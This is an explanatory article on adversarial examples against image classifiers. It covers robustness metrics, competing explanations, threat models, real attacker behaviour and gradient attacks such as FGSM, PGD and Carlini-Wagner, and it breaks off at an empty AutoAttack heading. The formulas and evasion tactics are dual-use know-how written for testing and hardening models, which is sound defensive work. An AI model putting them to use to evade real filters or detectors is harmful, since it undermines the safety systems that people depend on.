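# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers and the defences that work in practice

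## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong, although a person would still read it correctly. Some alterations are easy to see, such as a sticker on a road sign, but most research and most of the figures used to compare defences concern changes too faint for a person to notice.

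The weakness matters wherever someone has a reason to fool the classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) lists medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, surveillance and biometric recognition among the uses of these networks. Defences have improved over more than a decade of work, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still describes neural networks as "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

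### Images, losses and gradients

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, which the usual 8-bit file stores as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers normally divide these values by 255, so that they lie between 0 and 1 and the smallest step the file can record is 1/255. An image of 32 by 32 pixels then becomes a vector x of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or a point in 3,072-dimensional space.

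The classifier takes x and returns a probability for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. A loss function measures how bad the output is. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 means a loss of about 4.6. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

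Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image while the weights stay fixed. This gradient contains a rate of change for each of the image's 3,072 pixel values, and the sign of each rate gives the direction to change that value to increase the loss. Most attacks by someone who has the model's weights start from this gradient.

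### How researchers found the effect

Spammers were evading simple filters long before deep learning. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, work dating from 2013) showed that gradients give a general method for evading classifiers, even non-linear ones. They attacked support vector machines (an older kind of classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes) and small neural networks. One demonstration used a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack changed a 3 in steps of ten grey levels, up to 5,000 levels in total across 784 pixels, and the classifier labelled the result a 7. In a more practical test, on detecting malicious PDF files, adding five to ten keywords to a file got it past a linear classifier almost every time.

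Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the weakness in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two grey levels out of 255.

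Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do, even when the noise is much larger. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1. The digits became hardly legible, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The changes also transferred, meaning that images built against one network sometimes fooled another that the attacker hadn't used. For example, images built against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time.

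### Norms and budgets

The perturbation, written δ, is the difference between the altered image and the original. A claim of robustness means little without a limit on the size of δ, so researchers choose a norm, which is a way of measuring size, and a perturbation budget ε, which is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line length. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker may alter all 3,072 values of a small image, as long as none changes by more than eight grey levels.

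Four settings dominate the literature, largely because Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around fixed budgets:

- CIFAR-10, small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, at ℓ∞ 8/255
- CIFAR-10 again, at ℓ2 0.5
- CIFAR-100, photographs of the same size in a hundred classes, at ℓ∞ 8/255
- ImageNet, larger photographs in a thousand classes, at ℓ∞ 4/255. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, each image has 150,528 values.

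An ℓ∞ budget can't be converted into an equivalent ℓ2 budget, because each allows changes that the other forbids. Moving every value in a CIFAR image by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But that ℓ2 budget also lets an attacker move a single value by 0.5, which is half its range and about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits. A model with 75% robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 therefore can't be called more robust than one with 65% at ℓ∞ 8/255. The same ℓ∞ budget also allows larger ℓ2 changes in larger images. Moving every value in an ImageNet photograph by only 4/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1.

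### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the ideal sense, is the share that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The budget includes leaving the image unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can try every perturbation, and Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it infeasible at any realistic size. Researchers instead report the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack could lower it, so a weak or badly tuned attack makes a model look safer than it is. The common minimum test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and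 an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Certified accuracy gives a proven lower bound on robust accuracy.

Clean and robust accuracy can differ greatly. Salvatore and colleagues report 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 for an ordinary WideResNet, a widely used type of network, on CIFAR-10. Models trained to resist attack do much better. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the results of 186 such models from the leaderboard.

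| Setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

How closely these settings resemble a real attack is debatable. Croce and colleagues use budgets from earlier work, which kept them small enough that the true label would not change, and they consider robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the ℓ∞ norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice, because it gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to the same change across the whole picture. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that at 8/255,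 AutoAttack alters images so strongly that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that results on tiny images do not carry over to larger ones. However, AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, so the detection rates do not measure how well an attacker who knew about the detector would do.

### Why tiny changes are enough

A simple example is a linear classifier that computes a score s = w·x + b, with one weight for each pixel value. It outputs "A" when s is positive and "B" when s is negative. In this example, it has 3,072 inputs, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

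The attacker may move each value by 8/255, or about 0.0314. One such move shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314, which is negligible. But the attacker chooses the direction of every move, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, so all the shifts point the same way and add up to 3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.96. Suppose that s is the log-odds of class A. An image with a score of 0.5, to which the model gives a 62% probability of being A, ends at −0.46, and the probability drops to 39%. (A black pixel cannot go any darker, so on real images the total is somewhat smaller.)

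If a coin toss decides the direction of each move, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical size of the total shift grows only with the square root of their number. Here it is √3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.017, about 55 times smaller than in the worst case, even though the perturbation has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size. With n inputs, an average weight size of m and a budget of ε, the worst case moves the score by εmn, while random signs move it by roughly εm√n. A classifier can therefore tolerate a good deal of random camera noise and still fail under an attack that is no larger.

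### Competing explanations

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the εmn formula and used it to explain why networks are vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks consist largely of parts that behave almost linearly, because such parts are easy to train, and so share the weakness of the linear score. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. If near-linearity is the cause, a single step along the signs of the image gradient should greatly increase the error rate. On MNIST, a step of 0.25 raised the error of a linear classifier separating 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Near-linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on the same task would end up with similar weights.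 Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged, however, that their hypothesis does not explain every mistake that different models share.

The main objection, from Tanay and Griffin, is that adding pixels increases both the attacker's shift and the score w·x that the attacker has to overcome. Both grow in proportion to n, so the ratio between them stays the same. They checked this by enlarging the MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, and found that a linear classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many dimensions. The perturbation needed to fool it on 99% of the digits grew from an ℓ2 length of 4.6 to one of 31, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

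They also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Every image had noise in its left half, and its right half was either black or white. The trained classifier ignored the left half, so the only way to push an image across the boundary was to turn the right half grey, which would make the image ambiguous to a person too. In their account, adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes tilts along directions in which natural images hardly vary, until it lies close to the data. This tilt barely reduces clean accuracy, so ordinary training does little to prevent it.

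The objection seems right, but the worked example still holds, because the gap between the effects of a chosen perturbation and a random one does grow with dimension. However, we can't predict from linearity alone which classifiers will be fragile, because that depends on which directions in image space the model has learned to use.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to features that are useful but not robust. A feature here is any function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget. The paper argues that ordinary image collections contain many useful but non-robust features, patterns that people do not notice but a network uses because they predict the label. On this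 account, an attack changes these patterns so that they indicate the wrong label, while leaving alone the patterns that people see.

The best evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from training a network on relabelled images. The researchers added a small perturbation to each CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard network misclassified it, then relabelled the image with the class the network predicted. To a person, the images look mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat". A new network trained on them scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled test images when the wrong classes were picked at random. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible content would lower its test score. It still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned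 patterns in the perturbations that also help classify real photographs.

Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the outcome depends on how one finds the perturbations. Nakkiran changed the attack so that each step fooled the target network while ten other networks kept giving the correct answer. The resulting ℓ∞ perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a fresh network only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for a standard attack. A network trained on relabelled images of this sort learned nothing useful for classifying real images, scoring 2.5% on the real test set. Some adversarial examples are therefore defects of one particular model. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and said they had never claimed otherwise. As long as useful but fragile features exist, repairing such defects will not eliminate adversarial examples.

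*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) poses a more serious challenge. It found that the fragile features mostly do not help under methods of learning that use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, under the least favourable of four training methods, images carrying only fragile features gave 31% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, against 79% for images carrying only robust features. The paper therefore describes the fragile features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. This matters less to a defender than it might seem to, because most deployed classifiers learn from labels, and one that a defence stops from using a predictive shortcut can be expected to lose some clean accuracy.

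Newer work explains adversarial examples by how networks represent features internally. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) build on the fact that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. An attacker can then change many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a large change in the one that matters. Small changes add up in the same way in the linear score, but here they are changes to internal features rather than to the input. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis could vary the overlap, and vulnerability changed with it. In a real network, they could only show the reverse, that training for robustness appears to reduce overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that overlap is sufficient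 but not necessary for vulnerability. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects this account to the earlier one by arguing that robust training discards fragile features, so fewer features have to share the space.

Salvatore and colleagues measured the range of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies as "cat" vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of any one class vary, by the same measure, in about 10. A set that fills nearly the whole space lies close to every point in it, so any picture of a dog is close to some image that the network classifies as "cat". Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as the number of directions fell. The correlation does not explain why training produces such large classes, and even the most robust networks in the comparison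 had classes far larger than the classes humans perceive.

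## Deciding which attacker to defend against

A defender who knows why classifiers are fragile still has to work out who might attack a particular one, and how. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients directly, while one who sees only whether a website accepted a picture has to work by trial and error. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Writing one helps a defender choose which tests to run and which defences to use.

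### Writing a threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for describing attacks. The last final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts them by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's life at which they happen. A draft of a new edition with the same title (NIST, 2026), released in November 2026 and open for comment until December 18, uses the same headings but focuses on agentic systems, meaning AI systems that take actions themselves. In the 2025 edition's terms, someone who alters an image to fool a finished model carries out an evasion attack. The capabilities that matter most for evasion are control over the images the model receives and query access, meaning the ability to submit images and see the answers.

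The first thing to decide is the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one. A pirate uploading a film only needs the copyright filter to miss it, but an impostor at a face-recognition gate has to pass for someone on the list. An untargeted attack is at least as easy as a targeted one, so it is the stricter test of a defence.

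Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works, though they may be able to query it, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere between. If the system returns its confidence in each class, the attacker can use small changes in those scores to guide the search for an image that the model misclassifies. If it returns only a label, the search is harder, because most small changes to the image leave the label the same. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per image. An attacker with no query access can still build a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the resulting images also fool the real one.

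The value of inside knowledge to an attacker depends on the model. For *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study of military uses from the research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a small network to 73% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with single gradient steps. An attacker without the weights computed those steps on a substitute model.

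| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Weights, network design and training data | 8% |
| Network design and training data | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Secrecy gave this network almost no protection, but it helps a hardened model much more, as Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. Their adversarially trained network, which had learned from attacked images, classified 82.60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ℓ∞ 8/255, a white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 51.59%. Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes and checks the model's output scores, reduced it only to 81.32%. The same two attacks reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 2.25% and 42.67% respectively.

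The threat model must also state what changes the attacker may make. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five rules:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker starts from a given image and may make only changes that no person could detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker starts from a given image and may change it visibly, as long as it still shows the same thing. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match works under this rule, because viewers will put up with odd cropping.
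- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may present anything that looks normal to a person, such as a disguised face in front of a guard.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may make any image that carries a certain message, such as an advertisement in a spam email.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may present anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone.

Finally, the defender should check how the attacker would get the access described in the threat model. Eykholt and colleagues did this for a published attack on a system that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attack relied on a doctor or nurse having white-box access to the detection model. Getting that access would probably require help from the hospital's IT staff, who could bypass the model entirely. It is therefore sensible to control access to the model and the records before trying to make the model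 more robust.

### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. Yet nearly all the defence papers they surveyed, well over fifty, assumed an attacker who starts from a random test image and must keep the norm of the changes within a small limit. They note that such a limit usually rules out shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which people hardly notice.

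Their evidence is a set of reasoned examples, which they call sketches, rather than a count of attacks. Small perturbations can still be a threat, because an attacker who is free to crop, blur or repaint an image is also free to change it imperceptibly. A model that fails on tiny changes gives that attacker one more option.

To find out what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company then gave them data from a working phishing detector. Phishing pages imitate the websites of well-known brands, and some companies now use machine learning to spot the visual resemblance (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*).

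According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages in July 2022 (4,600 according to Vassilev and colleagues) and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers picked out 100 of the others that showed signs of deliberate evasion. The phishers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, and none of the attacks from the research literature.

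This is the best direct evidence on the question, but the sample contains only pages about which the detector was unsure. If an attacker had used gradients to make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, that page would not have been included. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still cited the absence of any known case in network intrusion, but it relied on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it adds no independent evidence.

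Attackers who know the domain well can succeed with few queries and no gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get past a black-box phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so query counts alone don't measure the time people spent. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

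Criminals have fooled image models, mostly by crude means. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, when people were fraudulently claiming pandemic unemployment benefits. The fraudsters used masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. Prosecutors said in 2022 that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

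Eykholt and colleagues reviewed four documented cases, of which only one was a crime. In 2018, two fraudsters in China turned photographs of real people into lifelike moving faces with a deepfake app. They fed these to a face-recognition system through a modified phone that bypassed the camera, and used the resulting identities to issue fake tax invoices through a shell company. Security researchers were behind the other three:

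- One team found source code and passwords that the face-recognition company Clearview AI had left exposed on a server. With these, an attacker could have downloaded its models.
- Another team noticed that the email-security company Proofpoint included its model's scores in email headers. They sent many emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores and used the copy to design emails that evaded the original.
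- Researchers at the security company Kaspersky built a copy of their own malware detector from its answers, and used it to evade the detector.

In all four cases the attacker could query the model, or a copy of it, without limit. Eykholt and colleagues therefore suggest watching for the many nearly identical queries that precede an attack. They tested Blacklight, a program that compares each new image with the last 50 and raises an alarm at a near match. It caught 87 of 100 Square Attack runs against the hardened network, after about 22 queries on average. It still caught 67 when the attacker sent 35 rounds of harmless images between attacking rounds, but with longer gaps the attacker almost always won. The simulated attacks may have been unrealistically quick. They succeeded on every image, even though the network had resisted many attacks in the ordinary test, which suggests that the perturbations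 grew beyond the budget over repeated rounds.

Eykholt and colleagues cite several surveys in which people who build machine-learning systems were unaware of evasion attacks or unconcerned about them, and one in which they often had no clear idea of how such attacks work. They also mention a 2020 Microsoft survey that found concern in industry. Apruzzese and colleagues recall that Kathrin Grosse presented an extensive survey of practitioners at a research seminar in 2022, where attendees from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Practitioners' lack of concern is weak evidence of safety, since a company that doesn't know what an attack looks like is unlikely to notice one.

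### RAND's study of military uses

Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. They imagined a conflict in which one side uses AI to search camera images, radar and intercepted signals for a valuable object, and the other tries to hide it. They assumed that an enemy able to alter the digital images would already be inside the military's network and could do more damage there. A realistic attacker would therefore have to change the object or its surroundings.

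Zhang and colleagues fixed printed patches to a Jeep, drove it through scrub and desert, and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. To favour the attacker, they designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models. The patches reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests. In the real footage, they disrupted detection from low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Real surveillance aircraft fly much higher, and the researchers estimate that a patch would need to be at least the size of a football field to work from those heights.

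Radar gave a similar result. Simulated metal reflectors on vehicles reduced a detector's score for finding and naming them from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on such images raised the score to 56%. An enemy would also have to fool several kinds of sensor at once, and often has cheaper ways to hide.

These results apply mainly to hiding objects from overhead sensors. Zhang and colleagues did not study digital attacks or decoys, which would waste searchers' time with false alarms. The drone test used only one vehicle, a Jeep. None of the three models had a "Jeep" class, and one often misclassified it as a building. Cameras on the ground capture patches from much closer, as tests on commercial cars show.

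One of their calculations also looks too optimistic. They say that even if a patch worked 99% of the time, the AI would still identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video, or one frame in a hundred at 30 frames per second. They treat the frames as independent, but neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so a patch that fools one will probably fool the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

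### Why test the worst case anyway

White-box tests are useful even if real attackers rarely use gradients. The defender already has the weights needed to run them, and Vassilev and colleagues give testing a system against worst-case adversaries as the main reason to study white-box attacks. If no perturbation within the budget can fool the model, it doesn't matter what the attacker knows. Black-box tests don't give that assurance, because the next attacker may know more or search for longer.

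Secrecy can also fail, as it did at Clearview AI, and even an attacker who knew nothing about RAND's small network removed most of its accuracy. Attack methods improve too. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, and got around seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Most of the evidence on real attackers is several years old, and attacks that needed an expert then may be easier now.

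Eykholt and colleagues object that this standard has held back useful defences. If researchers assume that the attacker knows everything and can query without limit, they will dismiss measures such as query monitoring, which would slow most real attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

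A defender can accept both arguments by using white-box attacks to measure the model's robustness and the threat model to decide how much to harden it. For hardening, Vassilev and colleagues consider three approaches the most promising: adversarial training, randomized smoothing (which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer) and formal verification (which proves that no allowed change to the image alters the output). They warn that adversarial training and smoothing reduce accuracy and that verification needs a lot of computing power. They don't recommend how much risk to accept, since this depends on how the model is used.

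A white-box test gives the attacker full knowledge of the model, but it covers only the kinds of image change included in the test. A model with high robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 may still fail on a cropped or blurred picture, so the defender has to test those changes separately.

### Two worked examples

Suppose that one company runs a website with a filter that blocks banned pictures, and another uses a camera to find cracked parts on a production line. Their threat models might look like this:

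| | Upload filter | Factory camera |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Any user | A dishonest supplier or employee |
| Goal | A banned picture passes as allowed | A cracked part passes as sound |
| Knowledge | Accepted or blocked; perhaps a similar public model | Almost none |
| Queries | As many as the site allows | None, or a few parts per delivery |
| Permitted change | Anything that leaves the content recognisable | Changes to the part itself |

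For the upload filter, the company should start with the tricks people already use. It can crop, blur, mirror and frame a set of banned pictures, measure how many get through, and add the failures to the training data. The catch rate has to be very high, because users can keep trying. If the filter caught 99% of altered copies and each attempt were independent, someone who uploaded 100 versions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

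The company should also make it harder for attackers to search for a picture that gets past the filter. It can hide the model's scores and limit how often an account may upload near-copies of a blocked picture. It would have to compare uploads across accounts, since one person can open many, but this could cause false alarms when thousands of users innocently share the same popular image. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who has seen an attack method can train against it, so the filter's designers can respond to new tricks.

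The company next runs white-box tests, and label-only attacks on the whole system. An ordinary network will almost certainly fail them, so the company has to decide whether to use adversarial training. Adversarial training is reasonable here because anyone can attack the filter and a single success may do harm. But if the hardened model is less accurate on unaltered pictures, it will miss more banned pictures that nobody has disguised, or block more innocent ones. The company should compare those extra errors with the attacks it expects to stop.

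The factory has much less reason to accept such a loss. An outsider can't query the camera or change its images, and an intruder who could might find it easier to overwrite the result or stop the line. A supplier could try to disguise cracks, but would learn only which parts the factory sent back. Dust, changes in lighting and new versions of the part are more likely to cause errors than an attack, so the factory should first test the camera under those conditions, secure its network and have people inspect a random sample of accepted parts.

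The assessment would change if the camera's maker sold the same model to anyone. A dishonest supplier could then buy one and test disguised parts on it without limit before sending any to the factory.

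## Attacking an image classifier to find its weaknesses

Once defenders have written a threat model, they can start attacking the classifier. They usually take test images that it classifies correctly, fix a norm and a budget, and start with the attack that needs the least computation. A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, which anyone can check by running it on the altered version, but a failed attack shows only that one kind of search found nothing. Several of the methods below became standard because earlier ones had failed on classifiers that were in fact easy to fool.

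### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once. It then moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the sign function turns each rate of change into +1 or −1. The attack needs one forward pass to process the image and one backward pass to compute the gradient by backpropagation.

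The best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which Goodfellow and colleagues altered to fool GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time. They used an ε of 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon", although it still looks like a panda to a person. On CIFAR-10, with a larger step, the method gave another network an error rate of 87.15%, and the network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong answers. A defender therefore can't catch such images by rejecting low-confidence answers.

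A model that fails this test is fragile, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness. The gradient describes the slope of the loss at the original image, and in a deep network the slope may be quite different a short distance away. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images from the one-step attack at a budget of 8/255. The networks resisted that attack but had no resistance to attacks with several steps.

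Mądry and colleagues also point to an earlier defence that reportedly kept 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. This can't be right, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. So if a model still beats guessing at a budget of 0.5, a tester can tell that the attack isn't working.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

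xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any pixel value outside its allowed range to the nearest allowed value. The attack starts at a random point within the budget and increases the loss, which is the same as descending on the negative loss.

The table shows three pixel values over an invented run, with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255. Its numbers are all grey levels from 0 to 255.

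| | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 180 | 3 |
| Allowed range | 92 to 108 | 172 to 188 | 0 to 11 |
| Random start | 103 | 175 | 5 |
| Step 1 | 105 | 177 | 3 |
| Step 2 | 107 | 179 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 108 (cut from 109) | 181 | 0 (cut from −1) |
| Step 4 | 108 (cut from 110) | 179 | 0 (cut from −2) |
| Step 5 | 108 (cut from 110) | 181 | 0 (cut from −2) |

Value A rises to the edge of its range and stays there. Value C stops at black, since no pixel can go below 0. For value B, the loss is highest somewhere near 180, and the gradient changes sign whenever the value passes that point. The one-step method would have pushed B all the way to 172 or 188. PGD stays close to the best value, though with a fixed step of 2 it can only jump back and forth across that value.

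A single run can miss a change that would fool the classifier, so testers usually restart the attack from several random points and count the image as fooled if any run succeeds. On MNIST, a hardened network from Mądry and colleagues kept 93.2% accuracy against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. Extra steps mattered more for their CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness by more than ten percentage points.

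Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The perturbations it found were far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better perturbations, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose reported robust accuracy fell by only three points under later and much broader tests, but it has not held up for many other defences.

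### Searching for the smallest change

PGD tells a tester whether it found a successful perturbation within one chosen budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked instead for the smallest change that makes a model output a chosen wrong class t. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The Z values are the logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. With κ set to 0, f is positive while any other class has a higher logit than t, and falls to zero once t's logit matches the highest of the others. The first term keeps the change to the image small, the second pushes the model to choose t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too small, the search changes the image too little to fool the model, and if c is too large,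 it makes a larger change than necessary. The attack therefore tries 20 values of c by binary search, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each.

Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner wrote each altered value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range whatever w is, and searched over w. They then rounded every value to a whole grey level and checked that the image still fooled the model.

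On ordinary networks the attack succeeded for every image. With randomly chosen target classes, the average ℓ2 length of the change was 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of length 0.33 would alter each value by about one and a half grey levels. An ℓ∞ version of the attack could give an ImageNet photograph any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each value.

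Carlini and Wagner designed these attacks to test defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the softened probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded every time. Distillation had made the logits roughly a hundred times larger, so the probability of the correct class came so close to 1 that the computer rounded the gradient of the usual loss to zero. Adversarial examples still existed, but the older attacks had no gradient to follow to find them. This problem is called gradient masking, and the new attacks avoided it by working with logits. Distillation did increase the average change the attacks made to CIFAR-10 images from 0.33 to 0.60, but this is much less protection than the older attacks had suggested.

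The method was ten to a hundred times slower than most earlier ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, though no image took longer than a few minutes. In return, the tester gets an estimate of how much each image must change before the classifier gets it wrong. The estimated robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images that need a larger change than the budget allows. A defender who isn't sure which budget is realistic can look at the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget.

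### AutoAttack

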